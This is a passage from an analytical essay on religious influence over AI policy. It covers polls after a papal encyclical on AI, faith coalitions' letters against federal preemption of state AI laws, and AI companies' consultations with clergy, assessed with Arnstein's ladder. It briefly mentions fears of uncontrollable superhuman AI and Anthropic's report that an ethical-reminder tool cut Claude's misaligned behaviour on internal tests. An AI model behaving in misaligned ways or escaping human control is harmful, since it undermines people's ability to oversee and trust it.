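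A rise would have been hard to interpret anyway, because Americans were already becoming more negative about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Gallup (2026) reports that the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year. In September, Scanlon (2026) described in *Washington Letter* several more polls in which voters were worried about AI but cared more about economic issues. However, Pew's broader measure of concern was almost the same in June 2026 as a year earlier, which makes a large effect on the public as a whole unlikely. Catholics are only about a fifth of American adults, so a change among them alone might not show up in that measure.

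Leo's own popularity did fall. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) reports that 78% of American Catholics viewed him favourably in a survey that began the day after the encyclical's publication, down from 84% in the summer of 2025. Most of the fall was among Republicans. Pew's *More Catholic Democrats than Republicans View Pope Leo Favorably* (2026) reports that his favourable rating fell from 84% to 72% among Catholics who lean Republican and from 89% to 84% among those who lean Democratic.

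The encyclical is an unlikely cause, since a letter about technology gets far less attention than a quarrel with a president. In April Leo had condemned the war with Iran, and President Trump had called him "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy", according to Pew Research Center's *Most US Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026). That quarrel could still weaken the encyclical's influence if Republicans who have turned against Leo over Iran stop listening to him about AI.

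### Lessons from *Laudato Si'*

Researchers were better prepared for *Laudato Si'*, the encyclical on the environment that Pope Francis released in June 2015. They knew roughly when it was coming and could interview people beforehand. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania arranged 1,381 telephone interviews a week before publication and another 1,374 two weeks after it. The center's *Pope’s encyclical did not rally broad support for climate change* reports that the hoped-for surge in concern did not appear.

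Using these interviews, *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics* (Li, Hilgard, Scheufele and colleagues, 2016) found that people who had heard of the encyclical were more divided over climate change than people who had not. Liberals who knew about it were more concerned than other liberals, and conservatives who knew about it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics were hearing one thing from their church and another from their political allies, and many resolved the conflict by deciding that Francis was not a credible authority on the climate. Nan Li told Climate Home News that his appeal had "backfired" with conservative Catholics and non-Catholics.

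The evidence does not establish that Francis's encyclical backfired, because awareness of it was not randomly assigned. People who had heard of it probably followed the news more closely, and Americans who follow politics closely were already more divided over the climate. Some of the difference between aware and unaware conservatives may therefore have existed before the encyclical.

There is better support for the idea that people accepted or rejected Francis's message depending on how credible they found him. Asheley Landrum and four colleagues reached this conclusion, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017) reports. Liberals tended to find Francis more credible and conservatives less. One exception, hopeful for the Vatican, was that non-Catholics who knew about the encyclical tended to trust Francis more on how climate change affects the poor.

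Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used a panel, in which researchers question the same people before and after an event. This is a stronger design than comparing two separate samples because each person serves as their own baseline. They found that the encyclical changed Catholics' factual beliefs about climate change and led them to see it as a moral matter.

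Both results could be true. Suppose 60% of Catholics became 5 points more concerned about the climate after reading about the encyclical, and the other 40% became 5 points less concerned. Average concern among Catholics would rise by 1 point, and the gap between the two groups would widen by 10. A researcher looking at the average would report mild persuasion, and one looking at the gap would report polarisation.

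Francis may have had more success with people who already agreed with him. *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans*, a 2017 study, found that his message moved people already convinced about climate change to take up some kinds of activism. An organiser with the reach argument in mind would count that as success even if no sceptics changed sides.

*Pope Francis, climate message, and meat tax* reports an Italian experiment that asked people about a tax on meat and randomly showed them an argument linked to Pope Francis, a secular argument or neither. Naming Francis made no significant difference among people who merely identified as Catholic. Highly religious people supported the tax slightly less when they saw his name than when they saw neither argument, but this effect only just reached statistical significance and may not be real. The experiment gives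 no evidence that a pope's name makes devout people more supportive, at least of a meat tax.

Leo should meet less partisan resistance on AI than Francis did on climate change. When Francis published his climate encyclical in 2015, Americans had been divided by party over the issue for years, so a conservative Catholic who followed him had to break with his own side. A Republican can agree with Leo about AI without feeling disloyal, because the parties are much closer on it. In YouGov's poll after the encyclical, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

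That could change if Leo becomes a partisan figure and AI becomes a partisan subject. His admirers and detractors might then agree with his statements at similar rates only when they don't know he wrote them. Pollsters could test this by showing half of a random sample his words with his name and the other half the same words without it. If Republicans agreed less when they saw his name, campaigners would do better to use his arguments without naming him.

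Polls may also not capture Leo's influence over Catholic organisations, which is the influence he is best placed to have. These organisations run schools, universities and hospitals in most countries, and many of them buy AI products. A diocese that took subsidiarity seriously could let teachers and parents decide whether to use an AI tutor, and a large hospital group could refuse to buy a model if its maker would not explain how it had chosen the model's values. Both could start without majority public support or an act of Congress.

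## American religious coalitions and the fight over state AI laws

A Catholic hospital can refuse to buy an AI model, but its patients will still encounter models chosen by others at school, at work and on their phones. In the United States, most of their legal protection in those settings comes from state law. In 2025, 38 states enacted about 100 measures on AI, on subjects such as faked pornography, election deepfakes and government use of algorithms. Republicans in Congress tried twice that year to stop states from enforcing laws like these. Both times a coalition of religious leaders wrote to object, and both attempts failed. Many other people also objected, so it is hard to say how much the religious leaders contributed to the outcome.

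### The ten-year ban

Preemption is when federal law blocks states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a clause that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any law regulating AI for ten years. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws, such as those against fraud, that treat AI like anything else. Hung (2026) argues that the clause threatened to eliminate any local say in how AI is regulated.

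The clause was a moratorium. Ordinary preemption replaces state laws with a federal one, whereas a moratorium pauses the states' authority and need not put anything in its place (Center for American Progress, 2025). The House offered no federal standard for AI, so Americans would have had very little law written for AI for ten years.

The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority only if its provisions are about money, so Ted Cruz of Texas turned the ban on state AI laws into a condition on federal broadband grants. Cruz said the condition applied only to $500 million of new money, while critics feared it would reach the whole $42 billion programme.

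On 23 June 2025 the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders interested in technology policy, asked the leaders of both chambers to remove the ban. The fourteen signatories included an imam at Duke University, the directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government and the heads of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition. The best-known was Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), whose members include about 40 denominations. The signatories called the broadband condition "coercion" because a state would have to give up its AI laws to connect its rural towns. In a separate statement, the NAE also gave a theological reason, that God made people, not machines, in his image and technology must serve their dignity.

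Eight days later, on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin overstates how solid the opposition was. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for some child-safety laws, but she abandoned the deal the night before the vote. The ban was then certain to fail, so its supporters gained nothing by voting for it, and even Cruz voted to strike it.

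### The second letter

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again by November. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. On 24 November the Word & Wisdom coalition (2025), largely the June group under a new name, sent Congress a letter that reused most of the June text. The signatories dropped the broadband argument and instead cited the 99 to 1 vote and objected to "slipping this provision into must-pass legislation".

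The list of signatories had grown to 43, counting pairs of co-directors as one, according to MacKenzie's *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, a press release from the secular advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group was broad but lopsided. Mat Staver, whose organisation Liberty Counsel goes to court for conservative Christian causes, signed alongside Alex Sarkissian of the Buddhism & AI Initiative. Nineteen of the signatories were rabbis, although Jews are only about 2% of Americans. The imam from Duke was no longer on the list, and no other imam had joined. No Catholic bishop or Southern Baptist Convention official signed. Apart from the NAE, most of the organisations were small.

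About a week later, House majority leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the "best place" for preemption, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

### Do those nearest a community judge best?

Both letters rest on the claim that "those closest to a community are often best positioned to discern its needs". That idea is close to subsidiarity, which Pope Leo XIV later applied to AI companies, but the signatories present it as an American principle and attribute it to the Founders. An atheist could accept it, so it easily meets Rawls's standard for a public reason.

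Like subsidiarity, the claim supports local decisions about schools and hospitals better than local limits on dangerous models. State legislatures are also not always close to the people they govern. California's makes laws for 39 million people, more than most national parliaments do. If closeness is what matters, cities also need protection from their states, which often overrule them. The signatories praise localities but ask Congress to uphold the rights of states.

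The claim also has an ugly history, because Southern governors in the 1950s and 1960s insisted that their own people understood race relations best, and Black churches had to persuade Congress to overrule them. Several of the signatories lead Black or Latino Christian organisations and will know this history better than most. The signatories answer that they also want a "strong federal framework", provided it strengthens state powers and does not replace them. The Center for American Progress cites the Clean Air Act as a model because it sets a national baseline and lets states adopt stronger protections. A similar baseline for AI would protect people in negligent states from abuse.

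Two other claims in the letters are overstated. The signatories warn that a ban would "create silence" by locking out communities of faith, but those communities could still have lobbied Congress, as they were already doing. The signatories also say a ban would take power from the people's elected representatives. But Congress is elected too, and if it had openly debated a national AI law and decided to override the states, its decision would have had a good claim to normative legitimacy, even if the churches disliked it.

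The November complaint about procedure is better. A senator who opposed preemption but wanted to pay the troops would have had to vote for both or against both, and voters could not have told afterwards which one the senator meant to support. In Schmidt's terms, this is a failure of throughput legitimacy, and it would have been one even if the coalition had liked the provision.

### The case for one national rule

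In January 2026, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and its allies argued for a temporary, limited preemption of state AI laws while Congress writes a national law, in *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026). They pointed out that states had introduced hundreds of differing and often vague AI bills. A large company can pay lawyers to comply with all of them, though consumers would bear the cost through higher prices. A start-up may not be able to afford the lawyers, so a patchwork of laws could protect the large companies that many religious leaders distrust.

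The most interesting argument that R Street and its allies make against the coalition appeals to the coalition's own principle. AI companies usually build one model for the whole country, so a few large states can end up setting the rules for everyone, which R Street and its allies say "undermines democratic accountability". For example, a Baptist in Alabama cannot vote against a California legislator whose law changes how her chatbot behaves.

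That is a serious objection to state laws on how companies develop their most advanced models, such as California's 2025 law. It is much weaker against a law that punishes a man in Ohio for making fake nude pictures of a classmate, because that law doesn't affect people in Alabama. The number of bills is also a poor measure of the burden, since most bills never pass. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that states had generally restrained themselves, mainly because they wanted to attract AI companies and their investment.

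The proposal's main weakness is that states would give up their powers before Congress has agreed on anything to replace them. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, called preemption without a federal standard "legislative malpractice" (Whitford, 2025, *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*). R Street and its allies reply that existing laws and federal agencies would still apply in the meantime. But the industry's best reason to want a national law is that it would replace fifty state laws, so a company already free of state laws would have less reason to help Congress write one.

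### Religious support for AI

Evangelical statements on AI have mostly welcomed it with conditions, and the leaders who defended state laws were not trying to stop it. In June 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting passed a resolution on AI, one of the first by a large American denomination. It called for human dignity to be central to any rules on AI and urged Southern Baptists to help shape the technology early, before it had changed their churches and communities. It took no position on whether the federal government or the states should write those rules, and Southern Baptist resolutions do not bind individual churches.

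In May 2025, shortly before the House passed the moratorium, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump. Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* quotes their wish to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools" that cure diseases and solve practical problems. But they opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than humans and that nobody knows how to control. Both men have supported Trump, and they wrote as allies who wanted him to lead on AI. Their letter and the coalition's are about different dangers. A state ban on AI companions for children or a national ban on superintelligence would address only one of them.

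Kim has backed both causes and is also hopeful about AI. In a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim (2026) wrote of "transformational opportunities for improvement" but argued that AI will serve human flourishing only if people of faith and others direct it toward that goal.

Some believers want AI to develop faster. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel who now chairs the church technology company Gloo, has said he hopes his work will hasten Christ's return. Peter Thiel, an investor in AI and a Christian, gave private lectures in San Francisco in 2025 in which he suggested that the Antichrist could take power by promising to protect people from dangerous technology. He counted prominent critics of AI among those helping this happen. On that view, a strict AI regulator is a spiritual danger as well as an economic one. Both men have money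 in the industry, which is a reason to be cautious about their theology but doesn't refute it.

Others doubt the danger that Moore and Rodriguez described. In September 2026, Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* quoted British Christian scientists and ministers who thought predictions of human extinction were "overblown" or suspected the companies' motives for making them. Several still expected other serious harm. A legislator could find a Christian argument for almost any AI policy.

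### How much did the faith leaders matter?

By the time the coalition first wrote to Congress, the campaign against the moratorium was well under way. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, had objected in May, and 260 state legislators from all fifty states had done so on 3 June. Child-safety groups were also lobbying hard. Seventeen Republican governors joined the campaign a few days after the faith leaders did.

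Senators' explanations point to these other groups. Blackburn, whose home state of Tennessee has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, said the compromise could let technology companies go on exploiting children, artists and conservatives. *After Reconciliation*, published by Alliance for the Future and written by supporters of preemption who had just lost, attributes the result partly to lawmakers' concern for minors and public safety. Neither explanation mentions religion. The faith leaders also wanted to protect children, so they may have strengthened lawmakers' concern, but any parents' group could have done the same.

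The Senate vote cannot help to separate these influences, because 99 senators voted the same way. If the vote had been 52 to 48, researchers could have checked whether senators from states with many evangelicals were more likely to vote against the moratorium than similar senators elsewhere. Better evidence would come from the days before the vote. The NAE's statement included a link for writing to Congress, so somebody may know how many people used it and which senators they wrote to. If undecided senators who received thousands of messages from churchgoers came out against the moratorium sooner than those who received few, that would suggest the churches had some influence. Interviews with Senate staff would also help, as long as the interviewers asked what had changed the senator's mind before asking about the letter.

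A proposal that only religious groups opposed would be an even better test. Suppose Congress considered a bill that overrode most state AI laws but spared those on child safety. If child-safety groups dropped their opposition, the churches kept theirs and the bill failed, it would be much easier to credit the churches with its defeat. Such a bill could come up, because in a December 2025 executive order Trump told his advisers to draft a national framework that would override state AI laws but leave child-safety laws alone.

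There is a little indirect evidence that the coalition had influence. Americans for Responsible Innovation publicised the November letter on the day it went out, along with another from state lawmakers, which suggests that experienced lobbyists thought clergy would help. Their most likely contribution was political cover. The president supported preemption by then, and a Republican senator could oppose him more comfortably alongside the NAE and Liberty Counsel than alongside consumer groups. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that this cover changed a vote.

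The coalition's position seems to have been popular. MacKenzie cites a poll by the Institute for Family Studies in which Americans opposed putting preemption in the defence bill by three to one, with majorities against it in both parties. The Institute was itself campaigning against preemption, and one of its fellows signed the faith leaders' letter, so a neutral pollster might have found a smaller gap. If the result is roughly right, the signatories gave some organisation and moral weight to an opinion that religious people already shared with most of their neighbours.

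### Sermons and elections

In October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported on pastors as a political risk for AI companies. Preaching could reach millions of voters, unlike a letter to Congress, which needs only signatories. American tax law lets churches speak about legislation as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of their work.

Clergy are talking about AI. *Closed-door meetings and chatbot sermons* (Pho, 2026) describes a clergy meeting on it at the University of San Francisco that admitted no reporters. But the Lifeway and Pew surveys suggest that many congregations would not welcome a political sermon on AI.

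The midterm elections in November showed that AI can matter to voters. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question covered both subjects, so it also counted people who were angry about a data centre's effect on their electricity bills but had no opinion about chatbots. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the campaign's headline issue.

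Preaching would have the most influence in small elections. A party primary might have 50,000 voters, 20,000 of whom go to church every week. If a quarter of those churchgoers heard a sermon against a candidate who takes money from AI companies, and one in twenty of those who heard it switched to the candidate's only rival, 250 votes would move, changing the margin by 500 votes, or one percentage point. That would decide a close race but not most others. An AI company funding dozens of candidates might reasonably call this a risk, though not its largest.

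A panel survey of churchgoers, like the one on *Laudato Si'*, could test whether sermons have such effects. A one-time survey would be misleading because pastors tend to preach about what already worries their congregations.

### The law in December 2026

Since the two failures of 2025, members of Congress have offered more federal regulation in exchange for overriding the states.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal rules offered in return | Result |
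|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | No enforcement for ten years | None | Senate struck it, 99 to 1 |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Preemption | Little or nothing | Republican leaders gave up |
| House draft, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits of leading developers twice a year | Not passed |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override | Duty to design against catastrophe; power to block unsafe models | Talks stalled |

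Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the June draft two days after American Jesuits wrote to Congress about the pope's encyclical. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft ran to 269 pages and that House Democrats rejected it within hours, despite Trahan's part in it. Unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

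The Senate draft went further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report that Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a power to block the release of the most advanced models. Companies could challenge a block in court. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to senators, urging them to include binding safety standards and independent audits in the bill and to leave states free to add their own rules. The faith leaders had asked for much the same arrangement between Washington and the states, but no church or denominational body signed this letter, and it contains no religious argument. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

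Congress has therefore passed no general preemption of state AI laws, which remain in force unless a court strikes them down. Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order could not repeal state laws, but it revived the pressure that the faith leaders had called coercion in June.

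Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and take control in January 2027. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate, wants to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make them legally liable for the harm they cause (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He was answering a letter from Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, who called for a Senate committee on AI and described the fears of young people, families, farmers and AI experts. Hickenlooper did not mention churches or state laws.

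Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that the administration still prefers light regulation and could veto anything stricter. Hickenlooper expects the Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would normally need four Republicans to bring a bill to a vote and eleven to override a veto, which also requires two thirds of the House. Evangelical leaders have better access to Republican senators than most critics of the AI industry do, so they may have more influence over the next Congress than over the last one.

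## AI companies' consultations with religious leaders

Some religious leaders have written to Congress to try to change what AI companies may legally do. In 2026 religious leaders also began meeting the companies, which wanted advice on how their chatbots should behave. Anthropic has done the most to seek this advice publicly, and OpenAI has also taken part. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the meetings have changed, because the companies decide what to do with the advice and publish little about it.

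### The Faith-AI Covenant

The Faith-AI Covenant is a series of private roundtables at which religious leaders and AI companies discuss ethical principles for AI. The first took place in New York on 30 April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* names the organiser as the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva body that works on extremism and human trafficking. Its main partner is Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who went into British politics and now runs the AI firm Precognition. Shields hopes the meetings will eventually produce a "set of norms or principles" that companies will abide by.

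OpenAI and Anthropic both sent people to the first Faith-AI Covenant roundtable, held in New York. International Business Times UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* lists thirteen religious organisations that took part, including the Sikh Coalition, the Hindu Temple Society of North America, the New York Board of Rabbis, Masjid Muhammad and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Six of the thirteen are Christian, a smaller share than among the Future of Life Institute's grants. The meeting followed Chatham House rules, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. People speak more frankly under these rules, but worshippers have no public record of what anyone requested on their behalf.

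The organisers planned further meetings in Beijing, Bengaluru, Nairobi, Paris and Singapore during 2026, and a final summit in Abu Dhabi, but none in Latin America. *Plans for Global Roundtables Focus on Moral Boundaries of AI* later listed Shanghai instead of Beijing and added Rome. In the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *سنغافورة تستضيف غداً الاجتماع الرابع لمبادرة "ميثاق بوصلة الإيمان والذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) announced that Singapore would host the fourth meeting on 4 December, after New York, Paris and Nairobi. There had still been no meeting in China, where companies make many of the leading open models.

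The Nairobi meeting, on 13 October, had a more local agenda. Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable* (2026) reports that the All Africa Conference of Churches, Kenyan evangelicals and Muslim leaders discussed young people's well-being, extremist recruitment and whether AI systems represent African languages and values. The first three meetings do not seem to have produced any agreed norms. In December, Al Bayan still described the ethical framework as something the initiative would help to draft.

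Shields and Dana Humaid Al Marzouqi, who heads the Interfaith Alliance, explain their reasons in a Taipei Times column. They argue that AI already influences how billions of people make decisions, so technical staff should not choose its values alone. They also want developers to have a verified body of religious knowledge, based on consensus, to reduce inaccurate or harmful answers. But it is unclear who would verify it. Many churches reject the Latter-day Saints' view that they are Christians, and Pakistan's constitution classifies Ahmadis as non-Muslims although they consider themselves Muslims. Anyone compiling a reference work based on consensus would have to take a side on such questions or leave them out.

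Al Marzouqi and Shields name the United Arab Emirates as the chief inspiration for the Covenant, because the country has tried to build ethics into AI development. People of many faiths live there, but it is a monarchy that allows no political parties, which makes it an awkward model for anyone who wants the public to have a say.

### What the companies say, and what has changed

Anthropic sets out the values it wants its chatbot, Claude, to have in a long document it calls a constitution. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) describes the document as "a crucial part of our model training process". Askell and Carlsmith thank seventeen outside commenters by name in *Claude's Constitution*. The programmer Simon Willison noticed when the document came out that only two of them have religious titles, and that both are Catholic. Brendan McGuire is a parish priest in Silicon Valley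 with a degree in computer science, and Paul Tighe is a bishop who works at the Vatican. A third commenter, Brian Green, studies technology and theology at Santa Clara University.

The Philadelphia Inquirer credits "a host of religious and ethics leaders" with helping to create Anthropic's constitution, which seems to overstate their role. Anthropic's larger meetings with religious leaders began in late March, two months after it published the document, so they could influence only later versions.

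About fifteen Christians attended the first of these meetings, which lasted two days. The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior* reports that they discussed how Claude should respond to grieving users and whether an AI could be a "child of God". Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes a second meeting in late April with Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Latter-day Saint and Greek Orthodox participants.

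In May, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that the company had consulted scholars, clergy and others from more than fifteen religious and cross-cultural groups, which it did not name. The company wanted to learn how good character forms, not to align Claude with "any one tradition's worldview". It hoped the conversations might inform Claude's constitution, Claude's training and the behaviour the company tests for.

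The post describes one result of the consultations that an outsider can trace. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, participants kept returning to the role other people play in moral development, such as a mentor someone can turn to when under pressure to do wrong. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude called it just before consequential actions, and its rate of misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests.

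Anthropic gave no figures and did not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder rather than the pause. It could find out by comparing the tool with one that returned only the words "wait a moment". Even if the reminder works, it is not specific to any religion. The episode supports the knowledge argument for consulting outsiders, since a conversation with scholars gave engineers an idea worth testing. It offers little support for the representation argument, because no community had asked for the tool.

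To trace how a bishop's advice affected Claude, an outsider would need to know what the bishop said, whether Anthropic changed the constitution as a result, how it trained Claude on the new text and whether Claude then behaved differently. Anyone can compare published versions of the constitution, but Anthropic has not published the advice. The legal scholar Yuval Shany also points out, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that the constitution gives little detail on how the company uses it in training. An AI company could disclose as much as Warnock's committee on embryo research, which listed the people who gave evidence and printed its members' dissents.

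OpenAI has said less about religious advice. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", as Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) reports. Altman did not say how to set the weights. Weights based on population would give Christians 29% and Sikhs less than 1%. Many moral views also can't be averaged. Suppose a Hindu who won't eat beef and a Muslim who won't eat pork ask a chatbot to plan dinner. A menu with both meats would offend each of them, and halving the amounts would not help, so a sensible host would find out who was coming and plan the menu around them.

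OpenAI has been more open about consulting the general public. In August 2025 it published a survey of about 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave, and compared their answers with its Model Spec, which describes the behaviour it wants. It changed the document in some places where respondents disagreed with it, and explained why it had not adopted other changes. This consultation is easier to trace than Anthropic's meetings with clergy, although it shows only that the text changed.

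Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude Forgetting Us* compares OpenAI to a parent who sets rules and teaches manners, and Anthropic to one who has begun to ask what kind of person the child is becoming. If the comparison is fair, it helps explain why Anthropic has been more eager than OpenAI to talk to priests.

### Can religions agree on norms for AI?

The National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action* reports that religious leaders meeting in Athens in May 2026 reaffirmed a multifaith statement with five general principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. But few companies would object to these, and the first four could have come from an ordinary industry code.

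The G20 Interfaith Forum's paper on AI allows a more detailed comparison because it covers each tradition's concerns in turn. It is a draft, and some of its sections are based on input from very few people.

| Tradition | Main requests or concerns | Whose views the paper reports |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic | Strong laws, independent oversight, a ban on autonomous weapons | Popes and Vatican departments |
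| Muslim | Freedom to refuse AI, alone or as a community; caution about AI religious rulings | One scholar and one journalist |
| Jewish | Human agency, dignity and protection of children; rules that communities set for themselves | Mainly one scholar |
| Hindu | Wide access to AI and its benefits | A summit hosted by India |
| Buddhist | Protection of people's attention, especially children's | The Dalai Lama and unnamed scholars |
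| Eastern Orthodox | AI may assist human decisions but never replace them | Mainly one theologian |
| Latter-day Saint | AI must not replace revelation or human relationships | The Church's handbook and an apostle |
| Sikh | Service to others, benefits for the vulnerable, no entrenched surveillance or discrimination | Scholars, one of them named |

The Hindu entry is the weakest because it relies on a declaration from India's AI summit. India is constitutionally secular and has large religious minorities, so the declaration is poor evidence of what Hindus want. The paper's Shinto section names only one person, Audrey Tang, a former minister in Taiwan. One of the paper's three lead writers also runs the Future of Life Institute's work on religion, which may help explain why the paper, like the institute, insists that AI should always remain "a tool".

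The traditions agree most clearly on human dignity, though they explain it differently. Several also want people to keep responsibility for moral decisions. A speaker at a session of the Muslim Council of Elders, an international body of scholars based in Abu Dhabi, likewise said nobody should delegate such decisions entirely to machines. Protecting children is another common theme. The forum recommends a global task force on AI and children, a ban on autonomous weapons and a refusal to grant AI systems legal personhood. Governments could turn each of these recommendations into law without settling any theological question.

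The traditions have different priorities. The Indian summit aimed to widen access to AI, while the Muslim scholar Yaqub Chaudhary wants people to be free to do without it. A government could pursue both aims, but a village school with one budget might have to choose. The popes favor binding law, whereas the scholar David Zvi Kalman expects Judaism's most distinctive contribution to come from communities' own practices, such as Sabbath rules. Orthodox writers warn that giving machines spiritual authority is idolatry, but some Buddhists in Asia welcome robot monks.

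Agreement on a principle can also hide disagreement about cases. Every group at the New York roundtable would presumably agree that chatbots should protect children, but they might disagree about how a chatbot should answer a fifteen-year-old who asks whether it is wrong to be gay. Among the participants, the United Church of Christ supports same-sex marriage and the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese does not, so each might think the other's answer would harm the child.

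Drake and Emmer de Albuquerque Green argue that people have to find what religions have in common rather than assume it, and that imposing "a bland uniformity" is likely to fail. Shared norms therefore look feasible for outer limits, such as a ban on autonomous killing, and for honesty, such as a rule that a chatbot must never claim to be a priest. They look much less feasible for what a chatbot should tell people about sex, death or God.

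### Arnstein's ladder

Even perfect agreement among religions would not show that they had any power over AI companies. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* offers a way to judge such power. Arnstein had advised the US federal government on involving residents in urban renewal, and had seen officials hold meetings with poor residents without giving up any control. She ranked forms of participation on eight rungs by how much power people have over the result.

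| Rung | What happens | What it could look like at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | People run the programme themselves | A community builds and governs its own model |
| 7. Delegated power | People hold a majority of votes or a veto | An outside council can block a release |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides share decisions under agreed rules | The company needs a joint committee's consent to change a model's values |
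| 5. Placation | A few hand-picked people get seats, but officials can overrule them | A bishop joins an advisory board |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and promise nothing | The company invites comments on a draft |
| 3. Informing | Officials explain their plans, with little chance to reply | Engineers teach clergy how models work |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat people's objections as a problem to cure | A workshop helps pastors to overcome their fear of AI |
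| 1. Manipulation | Officials use people to make a plan look supported | The company puts clergy on a committee that only approves its plans |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power.

Anthropic's meeting in March belongs on rungs 3 and 4. The National Catholic Reporter says it was meant both to inform the fifteen Christian leaders about how AI models work and to get their feedback. Green told Scientific American that people in his session were keen to listen, but that there was also "a question of what do we do with this information". The clergy who commented on the constitution were also on rung 4. They had a better chance of changing something because they discussed the actual text, but Anthropic kept the final decision and gave them no seat on any body that makes it.

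OpenAI's survey of the public was also consultation, though unusually well documented. The Faith-AI Covenant is on rung 4 for now, since companies attend and listen but make no commitments. It could reach rung 6 if companies negotiated its norms with religious groups and agreed not to change them unilaterally. If they only signed a list of principles they already accepted and advertised the signatures, the Covenant would be closer to rung 1. None of these initiatives comes near the top of the ladder, where Te Hiku Media's control of its Māori recordings would belong.

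Arnstein's ladder has limits as a guide to legitimacy. Arnstein wrote about residents with little power, whereas an archbishop already has a good deal. A company that gave a council of clergy a veto would move up the ladder without giving ordinary believers or atheists any more say. A higher rung is also not always better. Under the principle of subsidiarity, a religious community should control how its own school uses AI but only advise on dangerous models. The ladder also ranks input legitimacy, so it does not measure whether advice works. If the reminder tool does make Claude safer, people will benefit however little power the scholars had.

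### Publicity and distraction

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence and was the American science envoy for AI under President Biden, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that these consultations are "at best" a distraction and at worst divert attention from more important things. She thinks Silicon Valley naively expected to find universal ethical principles, discovered that it could not, and is now trying religion to cope with ambiguity.

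If that is the plan, it is a poor one, because religions bring more disagreements. Anthropic could answer that it is asking how character forms, and that religious traditions may have useful experience with this even if they disagree about what is right. Whether the meetings are a distraction depends on what they displace. Shields says that "regulation can't keep up with this", and a legislator could take the Covenant's voluntary norms as a reason to delay regulation. But American religious leaders lobbied Congress for state AI laws before the Covenant existed, and the Covenant does not prevent them from continuing.

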